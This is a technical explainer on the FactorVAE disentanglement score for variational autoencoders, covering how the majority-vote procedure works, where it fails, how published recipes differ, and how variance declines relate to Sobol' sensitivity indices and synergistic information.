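# Matching learned latent dimensions to known attributes by variance: the FactorVAE score, its assumptions and its failures

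## Latent dimensions, known attributes and the idea of holding one attribute fixed

A neural network can compress an image into a short list of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each number will stand for. One may vary with the size of the object in the image, another with its colour, and a third with some blend of the two. It is easiest to find out which is which using test images whose properties the experimenter already knows. The experimenter runs a batch of images through the network, all showing objects of the same size but differing in everything else, and checks which number varies least. That number is the best candidate for size. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, used this idea to build what later papers call the FactorVAE score, which measures how accurately one can guess the fixed property from knowing only which number varies least. *Structured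 Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) still reports the score, and *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports it alongside the older metric that Kim and Mnih meant it to replace.

### Encoders, codes and the variational autoencoder

The *encoder* is the part of the network that compresses an input into a vector of numbers, called the *code*. Each coordinate of the code is a *latent dimension*. The *decoder* turns the code back into an image. Kim and Mnih's encoders map a 64 × 64 image to ten latent dimensions, or to six for one of their datasets, so the decoder has to rebuild 4,096 pixels from at most ten numbers.

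Kim and Mnih worked mainly with *variational autoencoders* (VAEs). For each input, the encoder of a VAE outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every latent dimension, so each input is represented by a small bell curve along that dimension instead of a point. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes every dimension whose bell curve departs from a fixed *prior*, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ² = 1. A dimension can stay away from the prior if it improves reconstruction enough to offset its penalty. A dimension that does not help reconstruction collapses to the prior, with the same mean and variance for every image, so it carries no information about any of them. When researchers evaluate a trained VAE, they normally use the vector of means as the code.

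Two variants recur in this literature. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) introduced the model of that name, which multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE adds a separate penalty for statistical dependence between the latent dimensions. The FactorVAE score is distinct from the FactorVAE model and can also be computed for other encoders. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) renamed the score "Z-min variance" to prevent confusion between the two.

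### Test data with known attributes

An *attribute* here is a property of the data whose true value the experimenter knows for every example. Papers also call it a "ground-truth factor", "generative factor" or "factor of variation". These values are rarely known for photographs, so most tests of the method use computer-generated images.

The standard dataset is dSprites, which Kim and Mnih call 2D Shapes. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) describe it in *dSprites* as a "unit test" for disentanglement. Each image shows one white shape on a black background. The images vary in shape (square, ellipse or heart), scale (6 values), orientation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. 3D Shapes (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*) also has one image per combination, but its images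 are rendered scenes of a coloured object against a floor and a wall. Its six attributes are floor hue, wall hue and object hue (10 values each), scale (8), shape (4) and orientation (15), for a total of 480,000 images.

Because dSprites contains every combination of attribute values, one attribute can be held fixed while the others vary. With orientation fixed at a single value, 18,432 images remain, and every shape, scale and position occurs equally often among them. The attributes are also independent across the whole dataset, so knowing a sprite's scale does not help predict its position. If a latent dimension varies less among images with the same scale, the reason cannot be that their positions also vary less.

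### Three properties of a good code

Kim and Mnih call a representation *disentangled* when changing one latent dimension corresponds to changing exactly one attribute, and that dimension is relatively unaffected by changes in other attributes. They took the definition from earlier work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues and conceded that it is simplistic because it does not allow for correlated or hierarchical attributes.

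The definition also runs several demands together. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, separated three of them:

- *Modularity*: each latent dimension carries information about at most one attribute.
- *Compactness*: one dimension, or at most a few, encodes a given attribute.
- *Explicitness*: a simple mapping, such as a linear one, recovers the attribute's value from the code.

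Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams independently proposed nearly the same list, under the names disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The "disentanglement" component of their DCI framework therefore corresponds to modularity.

A code can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose two dimensions store an object's angle θ as sin θ and cos θ and respond to nothing else. The code is modular because each dimension depends only on the angle, but it is not compact in the strict sense of using one dimension per attribute. Ridgeway and Mozer use this case to argue against requiring compactness, because a single number running from 0° to 360° puts 359° and 1° at opposite ends of its range, whereas the pair of coordinates keeps them close. In the β-VAE that Higgins and colleagues trained on dSprites, two latent dimensions encoded rotation, apparently as its sine and cosine.

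Explicitness can also vary separately from the other two. The same β-VAE scored above 99% on its authors' disentanglement metric, but a linear classifier they trained to read the actual attribute values from its code was right 43% of the time on average, and 20% of the time for rotation. Identifying one of 40 angles exactly is hard, and chance accuracy is 2.5%, but the gap between the metric score and the classifier's accuracy shows that knowing where a code stores an attribute is different from being able to read its value there.

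*Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) reports common agreement that a disentangled representation should have all three properties. There is less agreement about which of them the FactorVAE score measures. Ridgeway and Mozer say it measures modularity and compactness, and that the earlier metric of Higgins and colleagues measures only modularity. *L-VAE* (2025) classifies both metrics as measures of modularity, but it defines modularity as whether a change in one attribute affects only a single dimension, which Ridgeway and Mozer call compactness. It is therefore safer to rely on what the procedure computes than on the label in a results table.

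### Which dimension, and how good a code

Holding one attribute fixed can show which latent dimension encodes a particular attribute, such as size, and how cleanly the code as a whole separates the attributes. The FactorVAE score measures this separation with a single number. The votes used to compute it also give evidence about which dimension encodes which attribute.

The same score can reflect different levels of reliability for individual attributes. If five attributes are tested equally often, a score of 0.8 could mean that the guess is always right for four attributes and always wrong for the fifth, or that it is right 80% of the time for every attribute. Someone who only needs the dimension for size could rely on it in the first case, provided size is among the four, but less so in the second.

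Some work uses the procedure to match latent dimensions to attributes but not to score the model. Shi, Li and Xue (2023), in *Abstracting Concept-Changing Rules for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrix Problems*, trained a model called CRAB on an intelligence test in which one completes a 3 × 3 grid of images that follows hidden rules. The model divides its code into "concepts", each made of several latent dimensions. To find out what the concepts represented, the researchers fixed each attribute in turn and computed "variance declines", much as one does for the FactorVAE score. They did not use the results to measure quality, because more than one division of the attributes can be correct. For instance, a rule about the number and position of objects can stay whole or be split into a rule about number and a rule about position. On puzzles with a 2 × 2 arrangement of objects, CRAB spread number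 and position over several concepts and could still express the rules.

When CRAB rejected a candidate answer, Shi and colleagues identified the concept that differed most from the model's prediction. They then used the matches based on variance declines to name the error, such as wrong size or wrong type. A mistaken match would have made the explanation false without changing the model's choice.

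### The earlier metric and its flaw

Before there were metrics, researchers judged disentanglement by eye. They varied one latent dimension at a time, decoded the results, and looked at what changed in the image. These *latent traversals* remain the fallback for data without known attributes, but they are slow and subjective, and comparing many models would mean inspecting a great many of them. Higgins and colleagues therefore proposed a metric, now known as the β-VAE metric or Z-diff. For K attributes it works as follows:

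1. Pick one attribute at random.
2. Generate L pairs of images. The two images in a pair share the value of the chosen attribute, and every other attribute varies at random.
3. Encode both images of each pair and take the absolute difference of their codes, dimension by dimension.
4. Average these differences over the L pairs. The resulting vector, labelled with the chosen attribute, is one training example.
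5. Repeat many times, train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vector, and report its accuracy on new examples.

Taking differences within each pair removes the shared value, which can change from one pair to the next. A dimension that encodes only the chosen attribute contributes zeros, so a small entry in the averaged vector indicates that attribute. Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier so that it could not do any nonlinear disentangling itself.

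On dSprites they reported 99.23% for the β-VAE with β = 4 and 61.58% for an ordinary VAE. Their appendix explains that the classifier had to tell apart only four attributes, with shape left out, and that they discarded the lower half of the thirty scores for each type of model to exclude training runs that had diverged. Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues repeated the experiment in *β-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) with the same kind of architecture and kept all the runs. Their median for β = 4 was 95.15% with four attributes and 76.62% once shape was included. When they compared scores with traversals, they found that models with almost perfect scores generally had about two well-learnt dimensions of the five expected, and even those two may have been mixed.

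Kim and Mnih identified three weaknesses that help to explain such results. One is that the classifier needs training, so the score depends on the optimiser and how long it runs. In their tests, the score kept rising with more iterations, and a single evaluation took around half an hour on a GPU.

The classifier can also recognise an attribute from a weighted sum of several dimensions when no single dimension encodes it. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) likewise objects that the linear step can itself unmix the code, so high accuracy does not guarantee that the dimensions are interpretable. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) constructs a case with three attributes and three latent dimensions. Each dimension copies one attribute half of the time and another attribute the other half, so all three dimensions are mixed, yet the code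 scores 0.9967 on the metric. Fixing any one attribute shrinks the differences in two of the dimensions, and because this pair is different for each attribute, a linear classifier can learn to tell the attributes apart.

Kim and Mnih's most serious objection is that the metric can reach 100% when the code separates only K − 1 of the K attributes. A small example shows how. Let the attributes be horizontal position, vertical position and orientation. Let the code have two dimensions, equal to the two positions on a scale from 0 to 1, and let it contain nothing about orientation. Two independent, evenly distributed values on that scale differ by 1/3 on average. The averaged vectors are then:

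| Attribute that the pairs share | Averaged difference vector |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | (0, 1/3) |
| Vertical position | (1/3, 0) |
| Orientation | (1/3, 1/3) |

With 200 pairs per example, the number Kim and Mnih used, the non-zero entries typically differ from 1/3 by less than 0.02, so the examples form three tight clusters. A linear classifier can score horizontal position as 1/6 minus the first entry, vertical position as 1/6 minus the second entry, and orientation as a constant 0, then choose the attribute with the highest score. This classifies all three clusters correctly, identifying orientation by elimination even though the code does not represent it.

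Kim and Mnih found a trained model that behaves this way, a β-VAE on dSprites, again with shape left out. It used three latent dimensions for horizontal position, vertical position and scale, ignored orientation, and scored 100%. This does not mean that the 99.23% of Higgins and colleagues arose in the same way, since their plots show two dimensions that follow rotation. But the metric gives the two models nearly the same score, although only one of them represents orientation.

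The replacement still fixes one attribute but drops the pairs and the trained classifier. It puts the latent dimensions on a common scale, finds the one with the lowest variance in the batch, and uses a majority vote to predict the fixed attribute from that dimension's index. It has no optimiser to tune, and an evaluation takes a few seconds. Elimination no longer works either, because the vote uses only the index, not the full vector in which every entry is large. In the example above, when orientation is fixed, one of the two position dimensions would have the lowest variance by chance, and the vote would wrongly predict a position.

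## Computing the score and the table of votes

Each batch gives one *vote*, which pairs the attribute that all examples in the batch share with the latent dimension that varied least. To compute the FactorVAE score, one collects hundreds or thousands of votes and counts them in a table.

### The procedure

Let K be the number of attributes, and let zⱼ(x) be the value of latent dimension j for input x.

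1. Estimate the overall spread of each dimension. Encode M random examples from the whole dataset and compute the variance sⱼ² of each zⱼ.
2. Remove *inactive dimensions*, which carry almost no information about the input. A common rule removes every dimension with sⱼ² below 0.05. Call the number of remaining dimensions D.
3. Pick an attribute k at random, then pick one of its values at random.
4. Sample L examples that have this value, and let all other attributes vary at random.
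5. Encode the L examples and compute the *normalised variance* of each remaining dimension: rⱼ = (variance of zⱼ in the batch) / sⱼ².
6. Record the vote (d, k), where d is the dimension with the lowest normalised variance.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until there are B votes. Build the *vote table* V, in which V[j, k] counts the votes that pair dimension j with attribute k.
8. For each dimension j, predict the attribute with the most votes in its row: C(j) = argmaxₖ V[j, k].
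9. Collect N fresh votes by repeating steps 3 to 6. The score is the fraction of these votes for which C(d) = k.

The value from step 3 matters only within its own batch. Votes for size come from batches of small objects and of large ones, and the table does not record which.

For step 5, Kim and Mnih instead divide each dimension by its standard deviation over the full data and then take the variance in the batch. The result is the same, because dividing a quantity by sⱼ divides its variance by sⱼ². Dividing by L − 1 instead of L when computing the batch variances also leaves the winner unchanged, because it changes all of them by the same factor.

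Normalisation matters because an encoder can store one attribute on a large scale and another on a small one. Here is an invented batch in which all objects have the same size:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance over the whole dataset | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Variance in the batch | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Normalised variance | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Dimension 1 wins the vote because its variance in the batch is three quarters lower than its variance over the full dataset. Dimension 3 has the lowest variance in the batch, but this is only a tenth lower than its variance over the full dataset. The result would be the same if the encoder multiplied dimension 3 by 100, because both of its variances would grow by the same factor.

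A vote records only which dimension has the lowest normalized variance. Dimension 1 is clearly the lowest here, at 0.25 against 0.90 for the next dimension, but values of 0.50 and 0.51 would add the same count to the table.

### Latent dimensions that hold categories

Some models have latent dimensions whose values are categories. One that Kim and Mnih tested is InfoWGAN-GP, an image generator trained against a second network that compares its images with real ones. Its latent code for dSprites had four continuous dimensions and one with three categories, intended for the three shapes.

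The ordinary variance is meaningless for such a dimension because the numbering of the categories is arbitrary. If half of a batch falls in category 1 and half in category 3, the variance is about 1. Renumber category 3 as category 2, and it drops to about 0.25. Kim and Mnih therefore use a definition by the statistician Corrado Gini, which depends only on whether two values differ:

Var(x) = [1 / (2N(N − 1))] × Σ d(xₐ, x_b)

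The sum is over all ordered pairs from the N examples, with d = 1 if the two values differ and d = 0 if they are the same. Setting d = (xₐ − x_b)² gives the ordinary sample variance, so the formula extends variance to categorical values.

Suppose that a discrete dimension has three categories, and that 90 of the 100 examples in a batch fall in one category and 10 in another. There are 2 × 90 × 10 = 1,800 ordered pairs with different values, so the variance is 1,800 / (2 × 100 × 99), or about 0.09. If the three categories are equally common in the whole dataset, the overall variance is about 0.33. The normalised variance is then about 0.27, which could be low enough for this dimension to be selected over the continuous ones.

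### An example with 800 votes

Suppose that a dataset has three attributes (colour, size and angle), that a code has three active dimensions, and that 800 votes fall as follows:

| Winning dimension | Colour | Size | Angle | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 5 | 80 | 345 | Colour |
| 2 | 4 | 255 | 86 | 345 | Size |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 100 | 110 | Angle |
| Total | 267 | 267 | 266 | 800 | |

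The predictions are right for 260 + 255 + 100 = 615 of the 800 votes, a score of 0.77.

No rule that guesses the attribute from the winning dimension alone can do better on these votes than the majority vote. Such a rule makes one fixed guess for each dimension. For dimension 1, guessing colour gets 260 votes right, guessing angle gets 80 and guessing size gets 5. The guess for one dimension doesn't affect the votes in the other rows, so the best rule guesses the attribute with the largest count in each row. This is why Kim and Mnih can call the majority vote the optimal classifier. On fresh votes, the best guess is the attribute with the highest true probability given the winning dimension. The table only estimates these probabilities, so the majority vote can pick the wrong attribute when two counts in a row are close.

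The overall score is 0.77, but accuracy varies widely between attributes. The guess is right for 97% of the batches with a fixed colour and 96% of those with a fixed size. For angle, it is right for only 100 of 266 batches (38%), compared with a third for random guessing.

Reading the table by rows gives a different impression of dimension 3. It won 110 batches, 100 of which had a fixed angle, so a win for dimension 3 is good evidence that the angle was fixed. The reverse inference is weak, because other dimensions won most of the batches with a fixed angle. Determining which dimension encodes angle therefore requires the angle column as well as the row. The counts in that column are 80, 86 and 100, so dimension 3 leads narrowly.

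The majority rule also has no way to leave a dimension unmatched. Every row with at least one vote has a largest entry, so every dimension that ever wins receives an attribute, even if two attributes tie and the software has to break the tie. Nor does anything in the rule stop two dimensions from receiving the same attribute. Changing only the angle column of the example shows both effects:

| Winning dimension | Colour | Size | Angle | Total | Prediction |
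|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 5 | 130 | 395 | Colour |
| 2 | 4 | 255 | 130 | 389 | Size |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 16 | Size |

Dimensions 2 and 3 are now both matched to size, and no dimension is matched to angle. Dimension 3 is matched to size because size has 7 of its 16 votes, one more than angle has. The score is (260 + 255 + 7) / 800 = 0.65, and the guess is wrong for all 266 batches with a fixed angle.

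If no dimension is assigned to an attribute, all of that attribute's votes count as errors. When the K attributes come up equally often, the score therefore cannot exceed (K − 1)/K, and a code with only D active dimensions, where D is smaller than K, can score at most D/K. The β-VAE that scored 100% on the earlier metric while ignoring orientation used three dimensions for four attributes, so its FactorVAE score could be at most 0.75.

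These weak matches matter when researchers use the table to label dimensions. In *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations*, Ansari and Soh (2019) list the table's mapping of each latent dimension to only one attribute as an advantage of the score, and they print the labels next to their latent traversals. In the second table above, dimensions 2 and 3 would both be labelled "size", although one match rests on 7 votes and the other on 255. Printing the counts with the labels would show the difference.

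### Chance level and fresh votes

If the K attributes come up equally often, a guess that ignores the winning dimension is right with probability 1/K. Kim and Mnih point out that this probability does not depend on the number of latent dimensions. Chance is 0.20 for the five attributes of dSprites and 0.17 for the six of 3D Shapes. A code with a single active dimension also scores at chance, however well that dimension tracks its attribute, because it is the winning dimension in every batch.

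The chance level is exact only for votes that were not used to build the table. When the same votes are used to build and test it, chance differences in the counts raise the score. Suppose a code has ten active dimensions that carry no information about five attributes, and 800 votes are spread evenly over the rows. Each row then has 80 votes, an average of 16 per attribute, but the largest of the five counts will typically be near 21 by chance. Testing on the same votes gives a score of about 0.26, while testing on fresh votes gives 0.20. With 10,000 votes in the table, reusing them would give about 0.22.

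The inflation is much smaller for a code that separates the attributes well. In the first example table, the largest entry is far ahead of the next in two rows and clearly ahead in the third, so 800 new votes would almost certainly give the same predictions. Fresh votes matter most for poor codes and for rows with few votes.

### Published recipes

Papers that report the FactorVAE score do not all compute it with the same settings. The most influential alternative to Kim and Mnih's settings comes from Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), who released the evaluation code for *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* in a library called disentanglement_lib. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* follows the library's version, and *IB-GAN* (2025) combines the library's settings with Kim and Mnih's.

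| | Examples for the overall spread | Rule for inactive dimensions | Batch size L | Votes in the table | Fresh test votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Mnih | Full data or a large random subset | Remove if collapsed to the prior | 100 | 800 | None described |
| Ansari and Soh | 5,000 | None listed | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| Locatello and colleagues | 10,000 | Remove if variance is below 0.05 | 64 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
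| *IB-GAN* | Entire dataset | Remove if variance is below 0.05 | 100 | 800 | None described |

The recipes use considerably different amounts of data. Kim and Mnih's 800 batches contain 80,000 images. The recipe of Locatello and colleagues uses 15,000 batches of 64 images, plus 10,000 images for the overall spread, or 970,000 in total. This is more images than dSprites contains, so encoding every image once and looking up the codes can take less computation. More test votes make the score more precise. For a true accuracy of 0.77, the standard error is about 0.015 with 800 test votes and 0.006 with 5,000. Batch size and the rule for inactive dimensions can also change which dimension wins, so two scores are comparable only if these settings match.

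Only two of the four recipes in the table explicitly call for a separate set of votes for testing. Ansari and Soh build the vote table from 800 votes, then sample another 800 for the test. Locatello and colleagues use 10,000 votes for training and a separate 5,000 for testing. Kim and Mnih write that they "take the majority vote classifier from 800 votes" and do not mention a second set. If they tested on the same votes, their score is the sum of the row maxima divided by 800, as in the examples above. *IB-GAN* does not mention a second set either.

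Anyone who implements the score from the original paper will run into two further problems. The appendix gives the number of votes as 800, but when it defines the table a few lines later, it uses M for the number of votes and adds "so M=500". The figure of 800 is the safer reading, since both Ansari and Soh and *IB-GAN* adopted it. (Ansari and Soh use the letter M for something else, the number of images from which they estimate the overall spread.)

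The main text also defines the metric as the "error rate" of the classifier, but the reported numbers are accuracies. Kim and Mnih treat higher values as better, and their appendix gives 1/K as the accuracy of random guessing. Someone who took the definition literally would report 0.18 for a model with an accuracy of 0.82.

### The 2018 results and later use

Kim and Mnih used the score to compare their FactorVAE model with β-VAE on dSprites. They trained each model at several penalty strengths, with ten random seeds per setting. The best mean score was about 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for β-VAE, at nearly the same reconstruction error. The best individual models scored 0.889 and 0.814, respectively.

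Latent traversals showed that these two best models had learned horizontal position, vertical position and scale but had difficulty with orientation and shape, especially β-VAE. The scores fit this description. If the guess was always right for the two positions and scale, those three attributes contributed 0.60 to each score. The guess then had to be right for about 54% of the batches with a fixed orientation or shape to reach β-VAE's 0.814, and for about 72% to reach FactorVAE's 0.889.

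On 3D Shapes, the best individual model of each type scored a perfect 1.00 and the best mean scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a lower reconstruction error. Traversals from many seeds still showed both models having trouble with shape and scale, so the perfect scores are not typical of a training run. InfoWGAN-GP scored poorly on dSprites. Its traversals suggested that it had learnt only scale and was using the dimension with three categories, unsuccessfully, to encode position.

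Kim and Mnih also compared the new score with the metric it was meant to replace and found a correlation of 0.40, or 0.44 when computed on ranks. At a correlation of 0.40, a linear fit on one metric accounts for only about 16% of the variance in the other, though they call the correlation "fairly high". Choosing a model by one metric would often give a different result from choosing by the other.

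The 2018 figures are also hard to compare directly with later ones. Ansari and Soh trained FactorVAE on dSprites with the same penalty strength as Kim and Mnih's best model and obtained 0.909 for their best run, against 0.889 in the original. They changed the batch size, the number of training steps and the way the score was computed, so the cause of the small gain is unclear. Their own model, which learns correlations between latent dimensions, reached 0.905.

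The procedure has barely changed since. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) follows the same steps and tests the majority vote on held-out batches. The better of its two variants scored 0.977 on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars, and 0.957 on 3D Shapes. Some competing models reached 0.998 and 0.999 on 3D Shapes, so the score barely distinguishes between them.

The number of attributes matters when reading a score because it determines the score expected by chance. In the same comparison, an ordinary β-VAE scored 0.887 on Cars3D and 0.883 on 3D Shapes. Chance is 0.33 on Cars3D, which has only three attributes (the car's identity and two viewing angles), and 0.17 on 3D Shapes. As a fraction of the distance from chance to a perfect score, the results are 0.83 on Cars3D and 0.86 on 3D Shapes.

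Other recent papers describe the classifier loosely. *Decafs* (2026) states that the metric applies a linear classifier to the variation of the latent dimensions. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* mentions both a linear model and a "voter classifier". Computing the score with a linear classifier that takes the variances of all dimensions as input would bring back the elimination flaw of the earlier metric.

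## What a fall in variance measures and what it assumes

A vote records only the index of the dimension with the lowest normalised variance and discards the variances themselves. One minus a dimension's normalised variance is its *variance decline*. The average variance decline over an attribute's values is the share of the dimension's variance that the attribute explains on its own.

### The law of total variance

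Let z be one latent dimension and f one attribute, and sort all the images into groups by their value of f. The variance of z then splits into two parts:

Var(z) = E[Var(z | f)] + Var(E[z | f])

The left-hand part of the sum is the average variance within the groups, and the right-hand part is the variance of the group means. Together they equal the total variance. Each image's deviation from the overall mean is its deviation from its group's mean plus that group mean's deviation from the overall mean. Squaring this sum and averaging over all images gives the two parts and a cross term, which is zero because deviations from a group's mean cancel within the group.

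A batch in which every image has the value v comes from a single group, so its normalised variance estimates Var(z | f = v) / Var(z). Averaging over the values of f, weighted by how common each one is, gives E[Var(z | f)] / Var(z). Therefore:

average variance decline = 1 − E[Var(z | f)] / Var(z) = Var(E[z | f]) / Var(z)

Suppose that small, medium and large objects are equally common, that the mean of z is −1, 0 and 1 for the three sizes, and that z has a variance of 0.25 within each size. The group means have a variance of 0.67, so the total variance is 0.92. Fixing size therefore lowers the variance of z by an average of 0.67 / 0.92, or 73%, which is the share of the variance that size explains.

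This quantity is the square of Karl Pearson's *correlation ratio*, from the early 1900s. It is also known as the *first-order Sobol' index* in sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each uncertain input of a model contributes to the uncertainty of its output. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, note that the two are the same, and explain the index as the fraction by which the output's variance would fall, on average, if one could fix the input. According to *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018), Ilya Sobol' and two other groups independently proposed the correlation ratio for this purpose around 1990. Here the inputs are the attributes, the output is one latent dimension, and the model consists of the program that draws the image and the encoder that compresses it.

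Each vote in the FactorVAE score compares these shares across dimensions for one attribute. The more usual comparison is across attributes for one dimension. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli, 2020) lists the main use of the first-order index as finding the input that would most reduce the variance of a given output. Suppose size explains 30% of the variance of dimension 1 and at most 10% of any other dimension's, while colour explains 65% of dimension 1's. Dimension 1 will tend to win the vote when size is fixed, even though it mostly reflects colour.

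### Shares in a linear code

The share has a simple formula when a dimension is a weighted sum of independent attributes, each scaled to have variance 1:

z = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_K f_K

Variances of independent terms add, so Var(z) = a₁² + a₂² + … + a_K². Fixing attribute k turns its term into a constant and removes a_k² from the sum. The variance decline is therefore

a_k² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + a_K²)

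With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14, or 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. Because the weights are squared, an attribute with three times the weight of another gets nine times the share. The same formula gives the squared standardised regression coefficient, which equals the first-order index when the relationship is linear.

In a linear code, the fall in variance is the same whichever value is fixed, and the shares add up to 1, but neither is true in general. Even in a linear code, a dimension with a modest share can be selected if every other dimension has a smaller one. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* uses this to obtain linear mixtures that score a perfect 1.

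### When attributes matter only together

Suppose that f₁ and f₂ are independent, that each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that z = f₁ × f₂. The variance of z is 1. If f₁ is fixed at +1, z equals f₂, and if f₁ is fixed at −1, z equals −f₂. The variance is still 1 in both cases. The same holds when f₂ is fixed instead. The variance decline is therefore zero for both attributes, as it would be for random noise, even though the two attributes together determine z.

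The missing variance belongs to the *interaction* between the attributes. When attributes are independent, the variance of a dimension splits into a share for each attribute alone, a share for each pair, each triple, and so on, and all these shares add up to 1. For two attributes the formula is

1 = S₁ + S₂ + S₁₂

and in the example S₁ = S₂ = 0 and S₁₂ = 1. Five attributes give 31 shares, and fixing one attribute at a time reveals only five of them.

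One can detect interactions by reversing the experiment: fix all the other attributes and let only attribute k vary. The variance that remains, on average, as a fraction of the total is the *total-order index*:

T_k = E[Var(z | all attributes except k)] / Var(z)

The total-order index Tₖ equals the sum of all the shares that involve attribute k. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) derives both indices from the law of total variance, conditioning on the input itself for the first-order index and on all the other inputs for the total-order index. In the example, T₁ = T₂ = 1 while S₁ = S₂ = 0. If the two indices are equal, the attribute contributes to z additively. A gap between them shows that the attribute interacts with others but, as Lo Piano and colleagues point out, not which ones.

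The total-order index is easy to estimate on a dataset such as dSprites, which contains every combination of attribute values. We encode pairs of images that match on every attribute except k, whose two values are drawn independently. The estimate is half the average squared difference in z within a pair, divided by the overall variance of z. The older β-VAE metric uses the opposite kind of pair, in which the images share only attribute k.

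### Information spread over several dimensions

Interactions also matter when one asks where a code stores a particular attribute. Tokui and Sato (2022), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, address this with a framework that Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, had introduced for information in general. It divides the information that two sources carry about a target into three kinds:

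- *unique* information, which only one of the sources carries
- *redundant* information, which both carry
- *complementary* or *synergistic* information, which neither carries alone but which the two provide together.

The textbook example of synergy is the exclusive-or function, which indicates whether two binary inputs differ. The product of two ±1 variables is the same function with different labels.

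Tokui and Sato take one attribute as the target, and one latent dimension and the rest of the code as the two sources. Suppose a code has two dimensions, z₁ = f₁ × f₂ and z₂ = f₂. Together they determine f₁, because f₁ = z₁ × z₂, but neither alone helps to guess it. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here z₁ and z₂ each carry 0 bits about f₁ and together carry 1 bit.

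Researchers have not agreed on exact definitions of the three kinds, so Tokui and Sato calculate bounds that hold under any definition. The complementary information is at least the joint information minus both individual amounts, here 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. The upper bound adds the smaller of the individual amounts to this, giving 1 + 0 = 1 bit. All the information about f₁ is therefore complementary.

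The FactorVAE score cannot detect it. When f₁ is fixed, both dimensions keep their full variance, so sampling error determines the vote. The result looks the same as for a code that contains nothing about f₁. Tokui and Sato attribute this to the score measuring each dimension's variation separately.

Such codes also occur in trained models. On dSprites, Tokui and Sato found that β-TCVAE, another VAE variant that penalises dependence between latent dimensions, separated position and scale but stored orientation synergistically. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) makes the exclusive-or objection to almost all existing metrics. It proposes training a small neural network to predict an attribute from every dimension except the one matched to it. If the network still succeeds, the other dimensions hold information about the attribute, individually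 or jointly.

Tokui and Sato analyse one attribute spread over several dimensions and leave the opposite case, several attributes in one dimension, to future work. The distinction matters because swapping the decomposition's target with one of its sources can change the amount of synergy, as Williams and Beer show. To analyse z = f₁ × f₂ as a mixed dimension, one would make z the target and the two attributes the sources.

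### Why the fixed value matters

The share of explained variance averages over all the values of an attribute, but each vote comes from a batch in which the attribute has just one value, and a single batch can be far from the average. For example, suppose a dimension equals 1 for red cubes and 0 for everything else, in a dataset with four equally common colours and four equally common shapes. One image in 16 shows a red cube, so the overall variance is 1/16 × 15/16, or about 0.059.

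| Fixed colour | Proportion of red cubes | Variance | Normalised variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 1/4 | 0.188 | 3.2 |
| Average | 1/16 | 0.047 | 0.8 |

The dimension is constant when colour is fixed to blue, because no blue object is a red cube, but when colour is fixed to red its variance is more than three times its variance over the whole dataset. Lo Piano and colleagues and Puy and colleagues both note that the variance for one fixed value can exceed the overall variance, although the average over values cannot.

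Shape behaves the same way. The variance is 0 when shape is fixed to anything but a cube and 3.2 when it is fixed to a cube, so the average is again 0.8. Colour and shape each explain 20% of the variance and their interaction explains the other 60%, so the question of whether this dimension encodes colour or shape has no correct answer.

The dimension can also take votes from others that do have a clear match. Add a second dimension that tracks colour almost perfectly, with a normalised variance of 0.05 whenever colour is fixed, and a third that tracks shape equally well. With 400 batches per attribute, the expected votes are:

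| Winning dimension | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (red cubes) | 300 | 300 |
| 2 (tracks colour) | 100 | 0 |
| 3 (tracks shape) | 0 | 100 |

Dimension 1 gets the vote in three quarters of the colour batches because its variance there is 0, compared with 0.05 for dimension 2. Dimension 2 gets the vote only when the fixed colour is red. However, the average fall in variance for colour is 0.2 for dimension 1 and 0.95 for dimension 2, so comparing averages would match colour to dimension 2, even though dimension 1 has the most votes in the colour column of the vote table. The majority rule labels dimensions 2 and 3 correctly, but the score is only 500/800, or 0.63.

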